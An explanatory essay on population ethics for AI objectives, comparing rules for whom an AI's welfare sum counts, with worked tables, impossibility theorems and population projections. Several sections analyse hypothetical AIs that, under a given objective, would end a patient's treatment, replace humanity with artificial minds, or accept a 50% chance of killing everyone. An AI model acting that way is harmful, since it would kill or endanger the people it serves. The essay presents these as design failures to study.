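# Restricting an AI's Objective to People Who Will Exist Whatever the AI Does

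## Whom an AI's objective counts, and why some would restrict it

An AI system that plans ahead needs a rule for ranking the outcomes it could bring about, which researchers call its objective. A designer who wants the system to act for the good of people in general can give each person a number, measuring how well that person's life goes or how far the world satisfies that person's wishes, and then combine the numbers into a total or an average. Either way, the designer has to decide which people to include, and those people are the counted group.

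The most inclusive objective counts everyone who will ever live. A powerful system's actions would partly determine who those people are, so it could raise its score by influencing who gets born as well as by improving lives. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would therefore count fewer people, perhaps only those whose existence does not depend on the AI's choice, or only those alive when it makes that choice. Bill Hibbard's design for a value-learning agent uses a list of people fixed when the system starts, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition takes its goal from the idealised wishes of people now living. All of these rules are proposals for advanced systems that could change how many people live and who they are, not features of current AI products.

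### Welfare and wishes

Whose welfare an AI promotes is a separate question from whose wishes set its goal. An AI could take its goal entirely from the wishes of adults now alive and still spend most of its effort on people not yet born, because those adults care about their descendants. A single programmer could also write an objective that counts the welfare of every person who ever lives without consulting anyone else's wishes.

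An AI's objective can be restricted to living people's welfare or to living people's wishes, and neither restriction implies the other. If only living people's welfare counts, the AI would give weight to the good of later generations only where it affects the living. If it is their wishes that count, the AI would give later generations as much weight as the living want it to, which might be a great deal.

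The guidance that leading laboratories publish for their current models touches on both questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should weigh, such as developers and users, from those whose interests it should weigh, such as third parties in a conversation. It also says that Claude should care about humanity as a whole, without specifying which generations that includes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), a post about OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the rules and of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI revised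 the rules on October 29, 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that they were now organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. A passage of the revised text, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. The warning concerns whose judgement a model may replace, and it leaves open how much the welfare of unborn people should weigh. None of these passages gives a model the objective of maximising a sum over people, so none has to settle who belongs in the sum.

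### Ten people, or a hundred

A small example shows why a designer might want to restrict whom an AI's objective counts. Ten people each have a satisfaction of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI can either raise each of them to 0.8 or leave them as they are and create 90 new people, each with a satisfaction of 1.0. Creating them brings total satisfaction to 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 1.0 = 95, an average of 0.95 over a hundred people.

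| Outcome | People | Total | Average over everyone | Average over the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Help the ten | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Create 90 people | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Whether the AI maximises the total or the average, it should create the 90 people, although the original ten gain nothing. If it counts only the original ten, it should help them instead.

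Some people will not regard the unrestricted answer as a mistake. Ninety fully satisfied lives may be well worth having, and a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, would say so. The answer is more worrying, though, because the AI chooses which people to create. If satisfaction measures how far the world meets a person's wishes, the easiest way to a high score is to create people who want very little, or who want whatever the AI can most easily supply. Solving the ten people's troubles, which may be hard, would then raise the score less for the same effort. The AI would also have reason to continue past 90.

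An AI that maximises total satisfaction would create some people whom an AI that maximises average satisfaction would not. Suppose the 90 newcomers would have a satisfaction of only 0.4. Creating them raises the total from 5 to 41 but lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.41. An AI maximising the total might even make the original people worse off in order to create more people, since ten people at 0.8 have a total of 8, while 910 people at 0.01 have a total of 9.1. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this kind of change a Repugnant Transition: people on course for wonderful lives accept lives barely worth living so that a great many others can exist at the same low level. Total utilitarianism requires the change if the number of extra people is large enough. Maximising the average rules it out, but still favours creating anyone whose satisfaction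 would be above the current average.

### What the impossibility theorems add

There is reason to doubt that a cleverer formula than the total or the average could count everybody and still avoid such results. In population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people or different people exist, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems. Each lists a few conditions that seem hard to deny and shows that no complete ranking of populations can meet all of them. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied these results to AI objectives. He had simpler systems in mind as well as superintelligent ones. Software that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades off people's life spans, quality of life and fertility.

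The simplest theorem that Eckersley presents shows that four conditions conflict. To see how, suppose ten people each have a welfare of 100, which is very high, and that levels of 1, 2 and 3 are positive but very low.

- *Dominance Addition.* Making existing people better off while adding others with positive welfare does not make an outcome worse. So ten people at 101 together with a crowd of extra people at 1 are no worse than the ten at 100.
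- *Inequality Aversion.* If the crowd is large enough, an outcome in which everybody has 2 is at least as good as one in which ten people have 101 and the crowd has 1.
- *Egalitarian Dominance.* An outcome in which everybody has 3 is better than one in which the same number of people all have 2.
- *Quality.* Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare. Let the ten people at 100 be that population.

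The chain implies that the crowd at 3 is better than the ten people at 100. But Quality requires the ten to be at least as good as the crowd, so no consistent ranking can satisfy both.

Eckersley argues that letting the AI learn its objective from human choices does not help, because people who answer a series of such comparisons will express the same conflict. He proposes making the objective uncertain. The AI might treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank, or hold only a probability that one is better. He proves that this uncertainty cannot be tiny. If only one comparison in the cycle were left unranked, the others would settle it by transitivity, so at least two must stay open. If the AI uses probabilities instead, then in a cycle of n steps at least one condition has a chance of 1/n or more of being false in the AI's ranking, which is at least one in four for the four conditions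 above.

Restricting whom the objective counts is another way to avoid the theorem's contradiction. If the same people exist in every outcome, the contradiction cannot arise, because the chain gets from ten people to a crowd only by adding people. The total and the average also stop disagreeing, since the total is then the average multiplied by a constant.

A restricted objective, however, holds constant only the group it counts, and the rest of the world's population can still change. An AI that counts only the original ten people can rank the outcomes in the chain consistently, but its ranking violates Inequality Aversion. When everyone moves to 2, the AI counts the ten's fall from 101 to 2 but not the crowd's gain from 1 to 2. The restriction thus avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions, which disadvantages the people in the crowd.

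Other conflicts remain even when the same people exist in every outcome. If one outcome has five people at welfare 1.0 and five at 0.5, and another has all ten at 0.7, the unequal outcome has the higher total (7.5 against 7), but a designer who cares most about the worst off will favour the equal one. Arrhenius's conditions include several that compare populations of equal size in this way. Eckersley traces the theorems to a clash between total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering, and he expects similar clashes among goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. Computer scientists have proved impossibility results about fairness in automated decisions, and those do not depend on anyone being created. Restriction removes the conflicts that come from changing numbers of people, but the designer still has to decide how to weigh one counted person against another.

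Eckersley adds in a footnote that a designer can restrict the counted group without meaning to. Some methods have an AI infer its objective from the behaviour of the people it works with, all of whom already exist. Pooling their preferences may commit the AI to favouring the present over the future. The choice of whose wishes the AI follows then also determines whose welfare it counts.

### Person-affecting views and the non-identity problem

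Philosophers have debated similar restrictions for decades, with human choices in mind. A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for certain people, so that extra people add little or nothing. Thornley quotes Jan Narveson's summary of the appeal: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Many who hold such views also think that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, since if the person never exists, there is nobody for whom things go worse. Symmetric versions ignore the welfare of extra people entirely, while asymmetric versions count extra lives that are bad but not those that are good. Thornley thinks the advantages of person-affecting views are largely illusory, but his classification of them by who counts as extra is useful.

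Presentism, as used here, is the view that only people alive at the time of the decision count. (Philosophers also use the word for an unrelated theory of time.) In the ten-person example, a presentist AI helps the ten, because the other 90 are not yet alive.

Necessitarianism is the view that only necessary people count. A necessary person exists at some time under every option open to the decision-maker, and a contingent person exists under some options but not others. The ten are necessary and the 90 are contingent, so necessitarianism agrees with presentism about the example. But necessitarianism fully counts a child who will be born next year whatever the AI does, while presentism leaves that child out.

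Actualism is the view that people count if they do or will in fact exist. It is harder to use as a rule for choosing, because who will exist may depend on the choice. If the AI helps the ten, the 90 never exist, so only the ten count and helping them was right. If the AI creates the 90, they count too, and on a strong form of the view their satisfaction can make creating them right. The AI therefore can't use the rule to decide between the two options, because whichever it chose would turn out to be right.

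All restrictions based on who exists also face the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a society choosing whether to conserve its natural resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for people now and much worse for people later. But the choice also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they conceive children, and a child conceived at another time is a different child. Eventually, the people living with the effects of depletion would never have existed under conservation. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to name anyone depletion has made worse off, yet most people judge it the worse policy.

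Thornley illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two possible people. One option creates Healthy, with a welfare of 100, and the other creates a different person, Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. Neither exists under both options, so a strict necessitarian counts neither and may choose either. Thornley calls views with this result narrow. Wide views treat Healthy and Unhealthy as counterparts, as if they were one person whose life could go well or badly, and so require creating Healthy. To build a wide view into an AI, a designer would need a rule for pairing different people, and that rule would determine whose losses the AI counted.

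## Counting only people who exist under every option

Under narrow necessitarianism, an AI first lists its options. For each option, it lists everyone who would ever exist if it took that option. The people who appear on every list are the necessary people, and the AI ranks the options by their welfare alone.

In symbols, let the options be o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, and let E(o) be the set of people who ever exist if the AI takes option o. The counted group N contains the people who belong to all of these sets:

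N = E(o₁) ∩ E(o₂) ∩ … ∩ E(oₙ)

The score of an option is the welfare of the members of N under that option, added up:

V(o) = Σ wᵢ(o), summed over every person i in N

Here wᵢ(o) is person i's welfare over a whole life if the AI takes option o. The AI takes an option with the highest score. Each option has a single score, so the ranking cannot contain cycles. If N is empty, every option scores zero and the rule gives no guidance.

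Suppose an AI manages a small town's budget. Ana and Ben live there, and Clara's mother is pregnant with her. Dev will exist only if the AI builds a new housing district. The AI could also improve the clinic, or it could end the costly treatment that keeps Ben alive and spend the money on the others.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Clara | Dev | Everyone | Necessary people | Ana and Clara only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
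| Improve the clinic | 80 | 70 | 60 | – | 210 | 210 | 140 |
| Build the district | 70 | 60 | 65 | 90 | 285 | 195 | 135 |
| End Ben's treatment | 85 | 30 | 75 | – | 190 | 190 | 160 |

An AI that maximises everyone's total welfare builds the district because of Dev's welfare of 90. A necessitarian AI ignores Dev's welfare, since Dev exists under only one of the three options, and improves the clinic.

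### "Ever exists" and "exists at the end"

Ben dies early if the AI ends his treatment, but he has already existed, so he appears on all three lists. His early death lowers his lifetime welfare from 70 to 30. That loss of 40 outweighs the 20 points Ana and Clara gain between them.

A designer might instead count only the people who are alive at the end of the AI's plan under every option. Only Ana and Clara would then count, because one of the options kills Ben. Ending Ben's treatment would have the highest score, as the last column of the table shows. Ben would not count even in the choice between the clinic and the district, although he survives under both. A powerful AI could kill almost anyone, so this version of the rule would count almost nobody.

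If "exists" instead means "ever exists", everyone who is alive now or has already died is a necessary person, because nothing the AI does can change the fact that they have existed. An AI can do little about the welfare of dead people, but if the score measures how far the world meets people's wishes, dead people's wishes about their property or families would also count unless the designer excluded them.

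The rule prevents the AI from killing Ben for Dev's benefit, but it does not forbid all killing. If ending Ben's treatment raised Ana to 100 and Clara to 85, the option would score 215 and the AI should take it. The rule also has to measure welfare over a whole life. If it used Ben's average welfare per year, the AI could improve his score by killing him before a painful old age.

### People common to all options, or to each pair

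Necessitarianism compares all the options at once. An AI could also compare them two at a time, counting only the people who exist under both. Thornley calls this comparativism. It agrees with necessitarianism when there are only two options, but when there are three or more, a person who exists under only two of them counts only in the comparison between those two.

Economists have used pairwise comparison to study population growth. They call an allocation of resources Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. That definition assumes a fixed set of people, so it doesn't help when parents decide how many children to have. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, proposed two replacements. P-efficiency includes all potential people, so it needs a welfare level for those who never exist. A-efficiency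 compares two allocations only by the people alive in both, and requires that no feasible alternative make some of those people better off and none of them worse off.

The economists' technical appendix, *Supplement to “Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth”* (2007), includes an example in which the two definitions disagree. Parents divide their resources between their own consumption and raising children, whom they care about. When the children grow up, their production causes pollution that harms everyone in their generation. Among allocations that treat everyone in a generation alike, exactly one is A-efficient, while P-efficiency allows that allocation's number of children per parent or more. If parents have more children than the A-efficient number, having fewer would make both the parents and the remaining children better off. The other children would lose lives worth living,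 but A-efficiency does not count their loss because they are not alive in both allocations. A government would have to tax children as well as consumption to bring about the A-efficient number.

Pairwise comparison can produce cycles. Suppose there are three options and three possible people, each of whom exists under two of the options:

| Option | Kai | Lena | Milo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
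| 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | – | 2 | 1 |

Only Kai exists under both options 1 and 2, and Kai does better under 2. Only Lena exists under both 2 and 3, and Lena does better under 3. Only Milo exists under both 3 and 1, and Milo does better under 1. So 2 is better than 1, 3 is better than 2, and 1 is better than 3. None of the options is A-efficient. Nobody exists under all three options, so a necessitarian would count nobody and treat all three as equally good.

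Such total failures are rare in the economists' setting, because the first generation exists whatever happens. Suppose a fourth person, Nora, exists under all three options and has a welfare of 5.01 under option 1 and 5 under the others. Moving from 1 to 2 now makes Nora slightly worse off, so it no longer counts as an improvement, and option 1 is A-efficient. Golosov and colleagues prove a general version of this by maximising a weighted sum of the first generation's welfare. If only one allocation achieves the maximum, it must be A-efficient, because any improvement on it would leave everyone in the first generation at least as well off and so would also achieve the maximum. If several allocations tie, an arbitrarily small change in the first generation's preferences breaks the tie.

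The presence of necessary people can therefore guarantee that an A-efficient option exists. But a change counts as an improvement under A-efficiency only if it harms nobody in the comparison, so many options are often A-efficient, and an AI has to choose one. If the AI instead adds up gains and losses within each pair of options, Nora's hundredth of a point is too small to prevent the cycle.

### Benign addition

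In the philosopher Michael Huemer's benign addition case, one million people are alive and there are three possible futures. Adding up welfare to compare these futures in pairs leads to a cycle, through steps that resemble those in Eckersley's theorem.

| Future | Original million | 99 million extra people | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | – | 100 |
| A+ | 101 each | 1 each | 200 |
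| Z | 3 each | 3 each | 300 |

Only the original million exist in both A and A+, and they are better off in A+. Everyone in A+ also exists in Z, and Z has the higher total. But Z is worse than A for the original million, the only people in both. So A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. Thornley notes that comparativists usually add a rule to settle choices among three or more options.

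A necessitarian AI avoids the cycle by counting only the original million throughout. They have 101 each in A+, 100 in A and 3 in Z, so it chooses A+. A presentist AI does the same. Total utilitarianism favours Z, and average utilitarianism favours A.

An obvious objection to choosing A+ is that Z has higher total and average welfare, leaves the worst off better off, and makes everyone equal. The necessitarian AI ignores the 99 million people who would gain from Z, and it does so only because A was available. If A+ and Z were the only options, all 100 million people would be necessary and the AI would choose Z.

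One response, based on work by the economist Partha Dasgupta, has the AI first rule out any option that is impartially worse than another with the same number of people, and then choose what is best for the necessary people from the remaining options. The AI rules out A+ because it is worse than Z, then chooses A because it is better than Z for the original million. This result is fragile, because if Z had one more inhabitant, A+ and Z would differ in population size, so the first step would rule out nothing and the AI would choose A+ again. The procedure can also leave the necessary people much worse off. Suppose the original million would have 4 each in A and 200 each in A+. The total in A+ is then 299 million, still just below Z's 300 million, so the AI rules out A+ and leaves the original million with 4 each instead of 200.

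### Why actualism is unstable for a planner

Actualism would count the extra people if they are going to exist, which may seem fairer. But who will exist depends on the AI's choice, so whichever option it chose in the ten-person example would turn out to be right, while in other cases any choice would turn out to be wrong.

Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, gives the example of having to create one of two people, Misery or Equalmisery, who would have equally miserable lives. Spencer assumes that a miserable life is worse for the person who has it than never existing. On strong actualism, a term from Caspar Hare, the people who actually exist determine the value of every option, including the options not taken. If an AI facing this choice creates Misery, then Misery is the only new person who counts, and creating Equalmisery would have been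 better for Misery. If it creates Equalmisery, the reverse is true. An AI that predicts its own choice and then works out what it ought to do will always conclude that it ought to create the other person.

Hare also described weak actualism, which judges each option by the people who would exist if the AI took it, so the AI no longer has to predict its choice. In this case, weak actualism rules out both options, because each is bad for the person it creates. In benign addition, it rules out A because the people in A would do better in A+, and A+ because the people in A+ would have a higher total in Z. That leaves only Z, the worst future for the million people already alive.

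Spencer prefers a third version, stable actualism. If some option is best given what the AI actually does, and would still be best if the AI took it, then only such options are permissible. This rightly forbids creating a miserable person when the alternative is to create nobody. But Spencer acknowledges that the view is incomplete, because sometimes no option meets the condition, as in the choice between Misery and Equalmisery.

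Following actualism can also harm the people it counts. In *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Gustafsson (2024) describes a two-step choice in which an agent first decides whether to create Bob and then, if Bob exists, whether to favour Bob or Alice.

| Plan | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do not create Bob | 3 | – |
| Create Bob, then favour Bob | 2 | 5 |
| Create Bob, then favour Alice | 4 | 1 |

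At the second step Bob's existence is settled, so both people count, and the agent favours Bob because 7 is more than 5. At the first step, the agent predicts that creating Bob would leave Alice with 2, so it does not create him. Alice is then the only person who exists, so only she counts, yet she has 3 when she could have had 4.

Even if the agent chooses a whole plan at once, which plan is best under actualism depends on which plan the agent expects to follow. If it expects not to create Bob, only Alice counts, and the third plan is best. If it expects to follow the third plan, Bob counts as well, and the second plan is best. Only the second plan stays best once the agent expects to follow it, and it is the worst of the three for Alice.

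A necessitarian AI choosing among the three plans counts only Alice, whatever it expects to do, and chooses the third. But after the first step, Bob exists under both remaining options, so if the AI worked out again whom to count, it would include Bob and favour him. An AI that foresaw this would not create Bob, and Alice would end up with 3, just as under actualism. Necessitarianism does better than actualism here only if the AI can commit itself to a plan.

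### Replacing people with happier beings

Whether a rule protects living people matters most when an AI could replace them with beings whose lives would go better. Three possible futures with different numbers of humans and artificial minds illustrate this. The artificial minds are conscious but are not copies of anyone.

| Future | 8 billion people now alive | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds |
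|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | none |
| Humans with servants | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 trillion at 1 each |
| Replacement | 10 each | never born | 11 trillion at 10,000 each |

In the replacement future, the AI kills everyone now alive, which is why their lifetime welfare is so low. Total and average utilitarianism both favour this future by a wide margin.

Some person-affecting views also favour replacement, in which everyone is killed. Weak actualism does, because replacement is the only future that is best for the people who would exist in it. So do harm-minimisation views, which, as Thornley describes them, tell us to minimise the amount by which people's welfare falls short of what it could have been. On these views, someone who never exists cannot be harmed. Under replacement, each of the 8 billion people falls 1,990 points short of their best future,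 or about 16 trillion points in all. In the humans-only future, each of just over a trillion humans falls 1,000 points short, or about 1,000 trillion in all. The shortfall is larger still in the future with servants, since each artificial mind could have had 10,000 points instead of 1.

A narrow necessitarian AI would reject replacement, however many happy minds it would create. Only the 8 billion people now alive exist in all three futures, and they have 1,000, 2,000 and 10 points each. The AI therefore chooses the future with servants, as a presentist AI would. It gives no weight to the servants, whose lives are barely worth living, or to the trillion future humans, who are contingent because one of the options prevents their birth.

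Two common amendments to the narrow view weaken this protection. The first makes the view wide, so that the AI must create Healthy rather than Unhealthy. In a choice between humans only and replacement, under a wide view, each of the trillion future humans can be paired with an artificial mind, for a gain of 9,000 points per pair. The total gain is 9,000 trillion points, against a loss of about 8 trillion for the people the AI would kill. A designer who adopts a wide view to solve the non-identity problem may therefore give the AI a reason to kill everyone.

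The second amendment is to also count contingent people whose lives would be bad, as asymmetric views do. This gives the AI a reason to prevent miserable lives, which many people think it should have. But it could also give the AI a reason to kill everyone now alive, if enough of humanity's descendants would otherwise be miserable and killing were the only way to prevent their births.

### When the results are uncertain

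So far, the AI has known exactly who would exist under each option and how their lives would go. Thornley regards it as an open question how person-affecting views should handle risk. The most direct way to extend necessitarianism to cases involving risk is to count only the people who exist in every possible result of every option, and rank each option by those people's expected welfare, which is the average of their welfare across the option's possible results, weighted by probability.

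Under this extension, people now alive stay in the counted group, since they have already existed in every possible result. An AI therefore still could not justify killing them by citing the happiness of the people who would replace them. If the rule counted only people alive at the end, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying before then would exclude someone. People not yet born are much easier to exclude. If there is even a tiny chance that Clara's mother will miscarry, Clara does not exist in every possible result, so the AI ignores her completely, although she is almost certain to be born.

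The AI could instead determine the counted group separately for each way the uncertain facts might turn out. If the pregnancy has a 10% chance of failing whatever the AI does, Clara exists under every option in the other 90% of cases, so her welfare counts there. This is more sensible, but it requires the AI to know how chance events would have turned out under one option given how they turned out under another, and there may be no such fact. Also, if one option raises the risk of miscarriage from 10% to 11%, Clara exists under some options and not others in the extra 1% of cases, so the AI gives no weight to the life she would lose.

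An AI that leaves replacements' welfare out of its calculation can still put the people it does count at great risk for their own benefit. Suppose it can choose the humans-only future, which gives each person 1,000 points for certain, or take a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, everyone now alive gets 2,000 points. If it fails, they die with only 10 points each. With a probability p of failure, the expected welfare per person is 2,000 − 1,990p, which is more than 1,000 whenever p is below about 0.503. An AI that maximises expected welfare would therefore accept a 50% chance of killing everyone.

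The AI may also be uncertain whether a being counts as the same person as someone now alive. Suppose it could scan people's brains, destroy their bodies and run the copies on computers, with a welfare of 10,000 each. If the copies are the same people, this is far better for them than the humans-only future. If they are not, the AI has replaced the originals, who get 10 points. An AI comparing these two options by expected welfare would go ahead if it thought there was a 10% chance that the copies were the same people. Thornley expresses some sympathy for the view that such questions can only be settled by stipulation. In that case the 10% would not be an estimate of anything, and whether the AI killed everyone would depend on how its designer defined a person.

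Copying raises a further problem because one person can become several. Thornley imagines surgeons who can divide the brain of a woman, Anna, between two replicas of her body. Without the operation, Anna's life has a welfare of 80. With it, her welfare is 70 before the division, and each of the two resulting people has a welfare of 100 afterwards. If those two count as new, contingent people, a necessitarian AI should refuse the operation, although Thornley argues that the operation is better for Anna. If they count as continuations of Anna, their welfare belongs in the sum, and the AI can raise its score by repeatedly dividing necessary people. With enough divisions, it should prefer a vast number of successors with lives barely worth living to the original people living wonderful lives undivided.

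## Why a powerful AI leaves almost no future person independent of its choices

Narrow necessitarianism protects people who are already alive, but people not yet born have no such protection. Clara counted in the town example only because none of the three options prevented her birth, and a real AI would have far more options.

This objective excludes future people for two separate reasons. An AI's actions disturb the timing of conceptions, so different people are born depending on what it does. And if an AI can prevent a person's birth, that person's existence depends on the AI's choices even if it never uses that ability.

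### Disturbed conceptions

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argued that each person's existence depends on when their parents conceived them. A child conceived a few seconds earlier or later would almost certainly have grown from a different sperm cell and had partly different genes. Since people may disagree about whether that child would have been the same person, Parfit made the weaker claim that if someone had not been conceived within a month of the actual date, they would never have existed, because the egg would have been different too.

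The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a proposal that a couple's child could have had different genes and still been the same child. If that were right, more future people would exist whatever the AI does. But the entry questions whether such a theory could be justified, since it is hard to believe that your father's first child with another woman could have been you.

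Everyday actions can change who is conceived. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) give the example of driving to the supermarket. The driver slightly speeds up or slows down other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. The new person then affects other people's days, and so later conceptions. A single drive may change nothing, but an AI that plans deliveries or answers questions for millions of people alters many schedules at once, so almost any choice between two of its outputs will change who is born.

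A rough model shows how fast this spreads. Suppose that if both parents would exist under either of two options, each conception has a 0.9 probability of being the same under both. A child of two people now alive then has a 90% chance of existing under both options. A grandchild exists under both only if three conceptions stay the same, the grandchild's own and those of both parents, and a great-grandchild exists under both only if seven do.

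| Generation after the choice | Conceptions that must stay the same | Chance of existing under both options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 | 73% |
| 3 | 7 | 48% |
| 4 | 15 | 21% |
| 5 | 31 | 4% |
| 6 | 63 | 0.1% |

Six generations take roughly 150 to 180 years. This fits Parfit's estimate that one or two centuries after a choice between two social policies, nobody living in the community would have been born under both policies. The model treats conceptions as independent and ignores shared ancestors. It also keeps the probability at 0.9 throughout, although the disturbance would grow, so the real decline is probably faster.

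The more options an AI has, the fewer future people will exist whichever one it chooses. If an AI had 1,000 alternatives to a default plan, and each independently left 99% of next year's births unchanged, only about one birth in 23,000 would be common to all of them.

*Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) gives a climate version of Parfit's choice between conserving and depleting resources. In it, cutting carbon emissions would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people now alive and much better for the trillions who will live two centuries from now or later, but none of those trillions would exist under both options. A necessitarian AI would therefore count the small losses and ignore almost all of the gains.

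Parfit thought that people can usually ignore their effects on who is born, because they cannot predict those effects, and can treat the choice as if the same people would exist either way. An AI could do this too, but it would then be counting people whose existence depends on its choice, so it would no longer be following the necessitarian rule.

### Options that prevent a birth

The effects of an AI's actions take time to spread, but its ability to prevent births immediately excludes from the counted group anyone whose birth it could prevent. This is true regardless of which theory of personal identity is correct.

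Suppose Ann is alive and Cem will be born next year. The AI can take option X or Y, and neither affects whether Cem is born. It then gains a third option, Z, which would prevent Cem's birth.

| Option | Ann | Cem | Ann and Cem | Ann only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Y | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |

If X and Y are the only options, both people are necessary, and Y wins with a total welfare of 13 against 8 for X. If Z is also available, only Ann counts, because Cem would not exist under Z. X then wins with 6, against 5 for Y and 4 for Z. Cem is still born, but with a welfare of 2 instead of 8, because the AI could have chosen Z, which it had no reason to do.

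Theories of rational choice usually require that adding an option nobody would take does not change the choice among the others. Comparing the options in pairs would meet that requirement here. Ann and Cem both exist under X and Y, so Y beats X, and Y also beats Z because Ann has 5 under Y and 4 under Z. But in other cases, such as that of Kai, Lena and Milo, pairwise comparison produces cycles.

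The group of people a necessitarian AI counts therefore depends on how much it can do. If an engineer connected the AI to the controls of a fertility clinic, it would stop counting the children of the clinic's future patients, even if it never interfered with the clinic. An AI that could kill or sterilise everyone, or persuade everyone not to have children, would count nobody who did not already exist.

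Some of the philosopher David Heyd's writing suggests a similar view about parents. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of it, a couple who could choose not to have a child cannot make that child worse off, even if they could have given the same child a better life. Heyd points out that a parent's choices usually affect other people too. Someone who leaves broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child may injure a neighbour's child, whose existence never depended on that person's choices.

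This reply works for parents because they control so few births. If an AI could prevent any birth, every future child would be in the position of the parent's own child, whose existence depends on the parent's choices, rather than the neighbour's. Parfit also described a case in which broken glass left in a wood wounds a child a hundred years later. He considered this a straightforward harm, since the child would have walked through the wood uninjured if someone had buried the glass. A necessitarian AI that could have prevented the child's birth would give the wound no weight.

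To solve this problem, a designer might forbid the AI to prevent births and remove forbidden actions from the option set before the AI works out whom to count. That would remove Z, and the AI would choose Y again. But conceptions are so sensitive to timing that the AI could also prevent Cem's birth by delaying the train that takes one of his parents home. To keep Cem in the counted group, the designer would have to forbid every action that might shift his conception by a few seconds, which would leave the AI able to do very little. A ban on sterilisation and killing therefore could not ensure that any particular child is born, though it could help ensure that people continue to have children.

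### How many people remain

If no future birth is independent of the AI, the counted group consists of people who have already existed when the AI starts. Its living members are the world's population at that time, which Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts at 8.30 billion on July 1, 2026, growing by 0.83%, or about 69 million people, a year. These figures are based on the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the current edition of the UN's official projections.

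Current pregnancies might add another 100 million. INED's *All countries*, a table of 2026 estimates from France's national institute for demographic studies, gives birth rates that imply about 127.5 million births a year in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. North America and Oceania, with roughly 440 million people, probably bring the total to about 132 million a year, or 99 million in nine months.

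Whether to include the 99 million now in gestation depends on when a person begins to exist. If that happens at conception, they already exist and must be counted. If it happens at birth, whether they will exist depends on the choices of an AI that could end pregnancies. The definition matters a great deal to them, but it changes the size of the counted group by only about 1%.

The number of living people in the counted group falls as its members die. The table below estimates how many of the people alive in 2026 will still be living at ten-year intervals, assuming life spans don't change greatly. The population totals are interpolated between published projections. In Statistics Times's figures, the population passes 9 billion by 2037 and reaches 10 billion in 2058. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports a UN projection that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion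 in the mid-2080s and be 10.2 billion at the end of the century. The estimate assumes that 132 million people are born each year for 30 years and 120 million each year after that, and that 5% of the people born since 2026 have died by each date.

| Year | World population (billions) | Born since 2026 and living | Alive in 2026 and still living | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.3 | 0 | 8.3 | 100% |
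| 2036 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 85% |
| 2046 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 74% |
| 2056 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 62% |
| 2066 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 52% |
| 2076 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 42% |
| 2086 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 30% |
| 2096 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 19% |

These figures are rough, especially the later ones. If births after 2056 were higher or lower by 10 million a year, the 2096 estimate would change by about 0.4 billion. The general pattern is more reliable. If an AI settled in 2026 on the group of people whose welfare it counts, it would be ignoring nearly half the people alive about forty years later. By the end of the century it would be ignoring about four in five, and everyone it still counted would be over 70.

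A weaker AI that could disturb conceptions but not prevent births would count slightly more people, because the disturbance would take time to reach everyone. Even on the generous assumption that it affected no conceptions for a year, this would add only about 132 million people.

### Long lives and distant civilisations

Some people who accept necessitarianism conclude that the far future hardly matters, since the people living then will be contingent. In 2019 Carl Shulman argued that this conclusion is too quick, because the welfare at stake for necessary people could still be enormous. He discussed three possibilities: people now alive might live far longer than people do today, distant alien civilisations might exist that our influence has not yet reached, and there might be vast numbers of copies of living people, if copies count as the same people.

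Life extension would stop the decline in the table. If people now alive had a 1% chance of living another 10,000 years, each would gain 100 years on average, more than twice the roughly 40 years a typical person has left. A powerful AI might develop the necessary medicine itself. The possibility of such long lives would greatly affect its priorities, since most of the welfare it counted could lie in those extra years.

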